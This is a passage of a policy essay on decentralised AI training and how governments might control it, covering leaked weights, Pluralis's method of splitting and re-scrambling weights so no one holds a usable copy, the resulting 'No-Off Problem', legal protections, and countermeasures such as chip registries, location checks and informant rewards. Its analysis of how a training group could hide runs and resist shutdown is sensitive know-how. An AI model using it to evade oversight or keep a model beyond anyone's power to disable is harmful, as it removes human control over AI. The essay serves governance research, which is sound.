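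In June two senators wrote to Meta that the leak had made the model "available to anyone, anywhere in the world, without monitoring or oversight" (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta*, 2023). They were criticising Meta, so they had no reason to play down the spread. The popularity of Vicuna, a chatbot that university researchers released at the end of March, is better evidence. Vicuna originally came as a list of differences that users had to add to LLaMA's own weights, so its popularity suggests that many people had those weights, though some had Meta's permission.

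The takedowns probably deterred some casual users, but nobody appears to have measured how many. In July 2023 Meta released Llama 2 for anyone to download, and the leaked original model soon mattered much less.

Meta also had a legal shortcut that a government would lack. American copyright law protects a host from liability if it promptly removes material that a copyright owner complains about, so hosts usually comply without waiting for a judge. No similar procedure appears to exist for a model that officials consider dangerous. Officials would have to persuade the host to remove it or get a court order, while the weights kept spreading.

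### A finished file and a live run

A finished model works as long as somebody has the file and a computer that can run it, but a training run in progress needs a steady supply of updates, recent checkpoints and new versions of the training program. Covenant-72B's public checkpoints on Hugging Face could be weeks old, so they were no substitute for the validator's checkpoints.

Withholding is therefore more likely to disrupt the run than to suppress the model. In a contest like Teutonic, peers get updates through the model files, because each peer downloads the current king before trying to beat it. Blocking the website that hosts the king would leave peers improving an outdated model until the organisers posted the files somewhere else.

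Organisers can often rebuild an update channel, though. In October 2020 GitHub removed youtube-dl, a program for downloading online videos, after a complaint from the recording industry. The developers kept releasing new versions through their own website, and GitHub restored the project in November. A training team could do the same if its peers knew which new address to trust. Peers who trust the wrong source can be harmed, as were users who installed a fake Bittensor package in 2024. A team can reduce this risk by signing each release with a cryptographic key, so that peers can check it wherever they got it.

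A three-week interruption did youtube-dl little harm, but one that long would seriously delay a training run. If the team could replace a repository in an afternoon, a state would gain much less by removing it.

### Models that nobody holds in full

Pluralis wants to train models with no complete weights file that could leak. *A Third Path* (Long, 2025) gives a commercial reason. If every participant had the full weights, anyone could run the model privately or sell access more cheaply, and the people who paid for the training would earn nothing. Long proposes that each participant hold only part of the weights and that users pay the network to run the model.

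Splitting the model is not enough by itself. A patient thief could take one part, leave, rejoin under another name and take the next, until the set was complete. The method proposed by Long, Hewa Koneputugodage and colleagues (2026), in *Unextractable Protocol Models*, makes parts collected at different times incompatible. Let V be the last table of weights in one part and U the first table in the next. At regular intervals, the two parts agree on a random table T that has an inverse, and change their weights:

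V ← VT

U ← T⁻¹U

The changes cancel out, because VT × T⁻¹U = VU, so the model's answers stay the same. Both parts then discard T.

An example with single numbers shows why this stops the thief. Suppose V is 6 and U is 5, so their product is 30. A change with T = 2 makes them 12 and 2.5, and a further change with T = 3 makes them 36 and about 0.83. The product is still 30 each time. But a thief who took the first part after one change and the second part after two would have 12 and 0.83, whose product is about 10. A real model has thousands of numbers at each boundary, so guessing the missing correction is hopeless. Newcomers also have to wait for two changes before joining, because a thief who held neighbouring parts at consecutive changes could work out the correction.

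Long and colleagues tested how much compute a thief would save by stitching together mismatched parts of a model and repairing the result through further training. With a model of about one billion weights, the stitched version initially performed no better than random. Repairing it took at least 60% of the compute needed to train an equally good model from scratch. This is a strong barrier, but it falls short of the standard in Long's 2024 paper, which required extraction to cost more than training from scratch.

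Changing the weights every 30 seconds added only about 3% to the time needed to run the model and 10% to the memory. During training, when the weights changed less often, the extra time was 1.6%. All these tests simulated the network on one machine, so they are weak evidence about how the method would perform over the internet. Pluralis doesn't list the method among the research behind Agora, its public training system.

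A state might manage to collect the whole model anyway, because the method assumes that any attacker controls only a tiny share of the computers. In the earlier example of a state that supplied a quarter of 128 peers, placed at random across 16 parts, the state would have about a 91% chance of holding any given part. Its chance of holding all 16 at the same moment would be roughly

0.907¹⁶ ≈ 21%

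After ten separate random placements, the chance of at least one success would be about 90%. The network could limit each participant to one part, but that would first require identifying which accounts belonged to the same owner.

The state could then inspect the model. It could also threaten to publish the weights, which would destroy the network's income. But publishing them would give everybody a dangerous model, so it would be an odd punishment for building one.

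### A network that has to stay running

If a network like this shuts down and loses one part, the model is gone for everyone. A state would therefore gain far more by denying access to a part than it would with Covenant-72B, whose files would survive any raid. Ordinary backups are also difficult because an old copy of one part no longer fits its neighbours. A useful backup must save all the parts at the same moment, and anyone who gathered those files would have the full model. Keeping more live copies of each part would protect against seizures but give a thief more chances to steal it.

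The network also has to attract paying users. Long and colleagues cite an earlier volunteer system that ran a 70-billion-parameter model at up to six tokens a second, which is tolerable for a chat but slow for long tasks. Users need a way to find the network and a way to pay it, and a government could put pressure on both.

As long as enough peers stay online, however, no single participant can switch the model off. Long calls this the "No-Off Problem". He argues that open training and shared control would still make such models less risky than those of a few large companies. In a later paper, he and his colleagues weaken that argument by conceding that the method prevents people from inspecting or disabling the weights and could help someone run a harmful service "without fear of takedown". They suggest that a varied group of participants should monitor the model and enforce rules on its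 use. But those participants would be earning money from the model, so a government would have reason to doubt that they would turn away profitable customers.

### What American law protects

American courts treat published source code as speech, at least in part. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a federal appeals court ruled that the government could not require a mathematician to get a licence before publishing encryption code. The court later withdrew its opinion for a rehearing that never took place. Another appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) that the First Amendment protects source code.

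That protection has limits. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), a third appeals court upheld an order that stopped a magazine from posting or linking to a program for unlocking DVDs, though the program remained easy to find. The court reasoned that the order targeted what the program did, not the ideas it expressed. The government could make the same argument about training software.

Weights are a harder case, and no American appeals court appears to have decided it. Programmers read source code to learn from one another, but nobody can read 72 billion numbers in the same way. Publishers of weights could reply that researchers communicate by exchanging and studying them. The outcome is uncertain, so a law against publishing weights would probably spend years in court. A law against operating a large training run would be easier to defend, because it would regulate an activity whether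 or not anyone published the result.

Export rules don't currently provide a way to withhold the code or weights. They generally exempt software and technology that anyone can obtain without restrictions, including weights under an Apache licence. In January 2025 the Commerce Department issued a rule that would have controlled the weights of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but it excluded open-weight models, and Covenant-72B was far below the threshold anyway. The department announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it. No replacement covering published weights appears to have taken effect, and in July 2025 the White House's AI Action Plan encouraged open-weight models.

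The exemption for published material comes from regulations, so the government could narrow it, as it did for encryption software in the 1990s. Such a change would face the same speech objections as a direct ban. A network built on Pluralis's method would be in a weaker position because it would keep its weights secret and so could not claim to have published them. If the government brought back a control on unpublished weights and set the threshold low enough, a peer could need a licence to send its part of the model to a newcomer abroad.

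## What does a collective give up if it goes underground?

A collective could escape much of the pressure described so far if it admitted only people it already knew, paid them in ordinary money and kept its models to itself. Most of its exposure comes from recruiting strangers, paying them on a public ledger and publishing the results. But it has good reasons for all three practices and would lose a lot by dropping any of them.

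### Strangers, tokens and published models

Closing enrolment keeps out government agents and, as with INTELLECT-1, can remove the need for a scoring validator. How much computing power a collective loses depends on who was supplying it. Pluralis could have turned away its volunteers on 19 May 2026 and kept 92% of its computing power. Covenant AI would have had to replace nearly all of its computing power, which would have cost about $2.6 million in rent over 90 days.

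A closed group also gives up its best chance to grow. Kryś and colleagues describe the projects' goal as gathering enough community computing power to build collectively owned models that rival the leading companies' products. It is unclear how much computing power a closed group would forgo, and they call for a precise estimate of how many graphics processors such projects could pool. They also think decentralised training might have an advantage with private data, such as car telemetry, because the owners could train on it without handing it over. Few owners would train on their data for a group that won't identify itself.

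Dropping the token removes the public payment trail, the block producers and most of the exposure to securities law. It also removes the investors, who pay for most of the work on a network like Bittensor. A secret group would need a rich backer or paying customers instead, and each customer would be one more outsider who knew about it.

A group that stops publishing loses its outside testers. After Prime Intellect released INTELLECT-2, other researchers' tests suggested that it performed worse than the model it was built from, though Kryś and colleagues say the decentralised training may not be to blame. A secret group could also make a model worse and never find out. It would also struggle to build the reputation that helps the field's start-ups raise money. It would lose less technical knowledge than it withheld, because it could still read what everyone else published.

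Governments would lose information too. Rahman raised the compression assumed in his simulator from 16-fold to 150-fold after reading Covenant-72B's results. If the best teams stopped publishing, such estimates would go out of date.

A group that made all three changes would be more like a secret company with many sites than a volunteer movement. Rahman's simulations suggest that dispersed training could exceed every current compute threshold, but they extrapolate from experiments with at most 16 peers and 16 billion parameters to models up to 300 times as large. How well a government could enforce a limit on such a company depends on the company's hardware, staff and suppliers.

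### More sites, more witnesses

Dispersed training is less efficient than training in one data centre, so it needs more hardware for the same result, which gives investigators more purchases to find. Splitting up the purchases doesn't necessarily hide them, because anti-money-laundering investigators already look for people who break large payments into small ones.

Somebody also has to install and repair the machines at every site. If n people know what the operation is for, and each has a probability p of reporting it during the run, the chance that at least one does is

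1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Suppose each site has three such people, and each has a 1% chance of talking. The chance that at least one talks is 3% with one site, 64% with 34 sites and 95% with 100. These figures are illustrative. Committed members would be less likely to talk, and a technician might not know what the machines were doing.

The argument is weaker for small runs. Covenant-72B had about two dozen active machines, and a few people could manage that many rented servers. The hosting companies would then be the main source of evidence. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rates the use of their billing records as "currently deployable", because the companies already track which chips each customer uses and for how long. But each company sees only its own customers. A company that hosted one of Covenant-72B's machines would have seen about 17,000 of the run's roughly 420,000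 processor-hours, or 4%. Ansari rates customer identity checks as "near-term", because they are simple for one company but need coordination between many.

Software can also recognise AI training from a machine's power use and network activity. It was right 95% of the time in the research that Ansari cites, but nobody has systematically tested it on customers who try to evade it. Most of the training it recognised would be legal, so investigators would have to work out which jobs belonged to a banned run.

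### How Rahman rates the countermeasures

Rahman recommends four measures against dispersed training:

| Measure | Against non-state groups | Against states | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry with location checks | High | Medium | Many chips already in use lack the necessary features |
| Rewards for informants | High | Low | One country's programme can't easily reach insiders in another state's project |
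| Registration by memory as well as speed | Medium | Medium | Evasion becomes costlier but remains possible |
| Short-notice inspections | Medium | Medium | A run may survive the loss of one site |

These ratings are one researcher's judgements, and no government has tried the measures against a hidden training run. Rahman expects the measures to work better together, because a rule that forces a group to use more sites also creates more potential informants.

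### Registries and location checks

A chip registry records who owns each advanced chip and when it changes owners or goes out of use. It is especially useful against dispersed training because a dispersed group needs more chips and so has more to account for. A location check then tests whether a chip is where its owner claims.

Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes a method based on delay. A server at a known place sends the chip a signal, and the chip replies with a cryptographic proof of its identity. If the reply takes t seconds and signals travel at speed v, the chip can be no farther away than

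d = vt / 2

Signals in optical fibre travel about 200,000 kilometres a second, so a reply within 10 milliseconds puts the chip within 1,000 kilometres of the sender. An owner can't make a distant chip look closer, because its signals can't travel faster than light. This method is accurate enough to show that a chip is in Malaysia and not in China, but not to find the building, so an inspector would still need the owner's address from the registry.

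In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the proposed American requirements untested and potentially infeasible. But Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026) reports that Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsors them, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately, though never in writing, that the company could comply. It also reports that the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group, found signal-based checks to be the cheapest option.

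Nvidia has since provided better evidence by announcing that it will require certain cloud companies outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track processors' locations. Rahman's claim that location mechanisms don't exist on current hardware now looks too pessimistic, at least for owners who cooperate. Rahman also wrote that some chips can never have them added.

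Tracking also has security risks. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* warns that attackers who broke into a tracking mechanism could locate or even disable chips in sensitive government systems. Rahman's "low" rating for the burden on everyone else may therefore be optimistic.

The requirements are part of the Chip Security Act, which was close to becoming law in December 2026. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that congressional leaders had agreed to put the act in the annual defence bill. Congress has passed that bill every year for half a century, but it still had to vote on this one.

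By itself, the Act would do little against a training collective. A June draft from the House Rules Committee (2026) covers only chips that are exported or change hands abroad, so it leaves out those that stay in the United States. The Act is meant to show whether chips have reached places like China, so a server rented legally in Malaysia would pass, whatever it was training. The Act also wouldn't let officials switch a chip off, though Foster plans a bill next year that would require each advanced processor to verify a licence before connecting.

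A chip that counted its own operations would be more useful for enforcing a compute threshold. Ansari puts this in the "requires R&D" category. Ansari also cites an estimate that the feature would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to reach enough chips, so a government that started now would wait at least five and a half years.

### Paying informants

Whistleblower rewards need no new hardware, so they could start much sooner. They would be modelled on the SEC's whistleblower programme, which the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *Issue Brief* credits with helping to produce over $6 billion in penalties in a decade.

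The U.S. Congress' *Stop Stealing our Chips Act* would create a similar programme for export violations. An informant would get between 10% and 30% of the fines collected. Informants wouldn't have to be American citizens and could report anonymously, though the Commerce Department could ask for their names before paying them. An employee fired for reporting could sue for reinstatement and double back pay.

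The Senate passed the bill on 20 May 2026, according to Congress Docket's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act*, and a House committee had approved a companion bill in April. The full House does not appear to have voted on either bill. The Senate bill is not among the three that Eastland lists as part of the defence package.

Even if the bill became law, someone who reported a training run would earn nothing unless the run broke export rules, for example by using smuggled chips. Rahman proposes a parallel programme to reward reports of unauthorised training, but that would first require a law against such training.

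The informant's reward also depends on the size of the fine. If the government collected $10 million from a company, the informant would get $1 million to $3 million. A $50,000 fine on someone who rented one server would bring the informant $5,000 to $15,000, which might not persuade anyone to risk their job. If the organisers had no money the government could collect, there would be no reward.

The bill also gives officials up to 60 days to decide whether a report is credible. If someone reported a run like Covenant-72B on its thirtieth day, the formal investigation might open just as training finished. An informant programme for training runs would need a much shorter deadline.

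### Counting memory as well as speed

The rules governments have proposed for registering clusters base the threshold only on processing speed. But the size of the model a site can train also depends on its chips' memory, and some chips have a lot of memory for their speed. Rahman would therefore add a second threshold of 1,280 gigabytes, the memory of 16 Nvidia H100s. A site would have to register if it exceeded either threshold.

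In his simulations, this cuts the largest model that an unregistered site could hold from 240 billion parameters to about 91 billion. A group would need about five times as many sites to train a model of the same quality, and a run of 10²⁵ FLOP would cost about 50% more. The extra sites may matter more than the money, because going from 34 sites to 170 in the earlier example would raise the chance of at least one report from 64% to over 99%.

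Rahman's claim that the rule would spare standard servers holds for a server with eight H100s, which has 640 gigabytes of GPU memory. But a server with eight of the newer B200s has about 1,440 gigabytes and would exceed the limit by itself. Many legitimate companies and universities own such servers. Regulators would have to register them all or keep raising the limit as chips improve.

### Short-notice inspections

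Inspecting even one site can be valuable, because the machines, invoices and staff there may lead to the others. Since a dispersed run can often continue without one peer, Rahman recommends inspecting all the suspected sites at the same time.

His main precedent is weaker than he suggests. He says the United States and Russia inspected each other's nuclear facilities 18 times a year from 2011 to 2022. The New START treaty allowed each side at most 18 inspections a year, and they stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic. The inspectors also went to declared bases, whereas a secret training site would be undeclared. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows challenge inspections of undeclared sites, but no member is known to have requested one since it took effect in 1997.

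Inside the United States, inspectors generally need a warrant to enter a workplace without the owner's consent, as the Supreme Court held in *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978). To inspect sites in another country, they would need a treaty and a government that honoured it. A government running its own secret project could refuse them entry, so Rahman's "medium" rating against states seems too high.

### Will dispersed training erode compute governance?

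Kryś and colleagues worry that developers could split a training run into pieces that each look too small to regulate. Rahman thinks the enforcement gap is growing. Heim and Pilz, however, told Transformer that governments could easily follow the chip purchases of the few companies able to train frontier models. Cloud companies already know who rents a lot of computing power, and could share that information to catch customers who split a run across several providers.

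Part of this disagreement arises because Heim and Pilz discuss the frontier, while Rahman measures runs against fixed thresholds. His largest simulated run is equivalent to 10²⁶ FLOP of training at a single site, about a fifth of the estimate for Grok 4, so his conclusion that dispersed training could match current frontier models goes further than his results. Ansari notes that frontier training compute has doubled about every six months, so a fixed threshold falls further behind the frontier each year. Dispersed training could therefore make such a threshold hard to enforce and still leave the largest companies well ahead. Kryś and colleagues expect those companies to keep their lead, partly because the companies can adopt any improvement that decentralised groups discover. They also think export controls will remain useful.

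The two sides also differ on how much hardware a run needs. Rahman's 10²⁵ FLOP example uses 544 processors, which many companies could buy without attracting attention. His 10²⁶ FLOP example uses about 75,000, a purchase that would be hard to hide. If dispersed training is less efficient at large sizes than he assumes, a run would need more processors and enforcement would be easier. Better methods would reduce the number needed. Reinforcement learning needs less communication between chips, so it could also make training easier to disperse, though Ege Erdil, then at Epoch AI, told Transformer that this was highly uncertain.

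It is even less clear how many chips are already beyond tracking. Nvidia calls the known diversion of controlled chips "a drop in the ocean" compared with China's existing capacity, but it has an interest in playing the problem down. The Financial Times found that Nvidia chips worth $1 billion had reached China in three months. In 2026 American prosecutors charged three people with conspiring to smuggle chips worth billions, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. Erich Grunewald, a researcher at IAPS, told Transformer that single shipments range from a handful of processors to 10,000. A shipment of 10,000 would be enough for Rahman's smaller example 18 times over, while the larger example would take nearly eight such shipments. There appears to be no public estimate of the total, which would also have to include chips that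 people bought legally before any registry began.

If the world's stock of AI computing power doubled every year and a registry covered every new chip, the untracked share would fall to about 6% after four years. That would be a large improvement for a government worried about the frontier. But a government trying to enforce a fixed limit of 10²⁴ or 10²⁵ FLOP would have to worry about the number of untracked chips, which falls only as they wear out or their owners register them.
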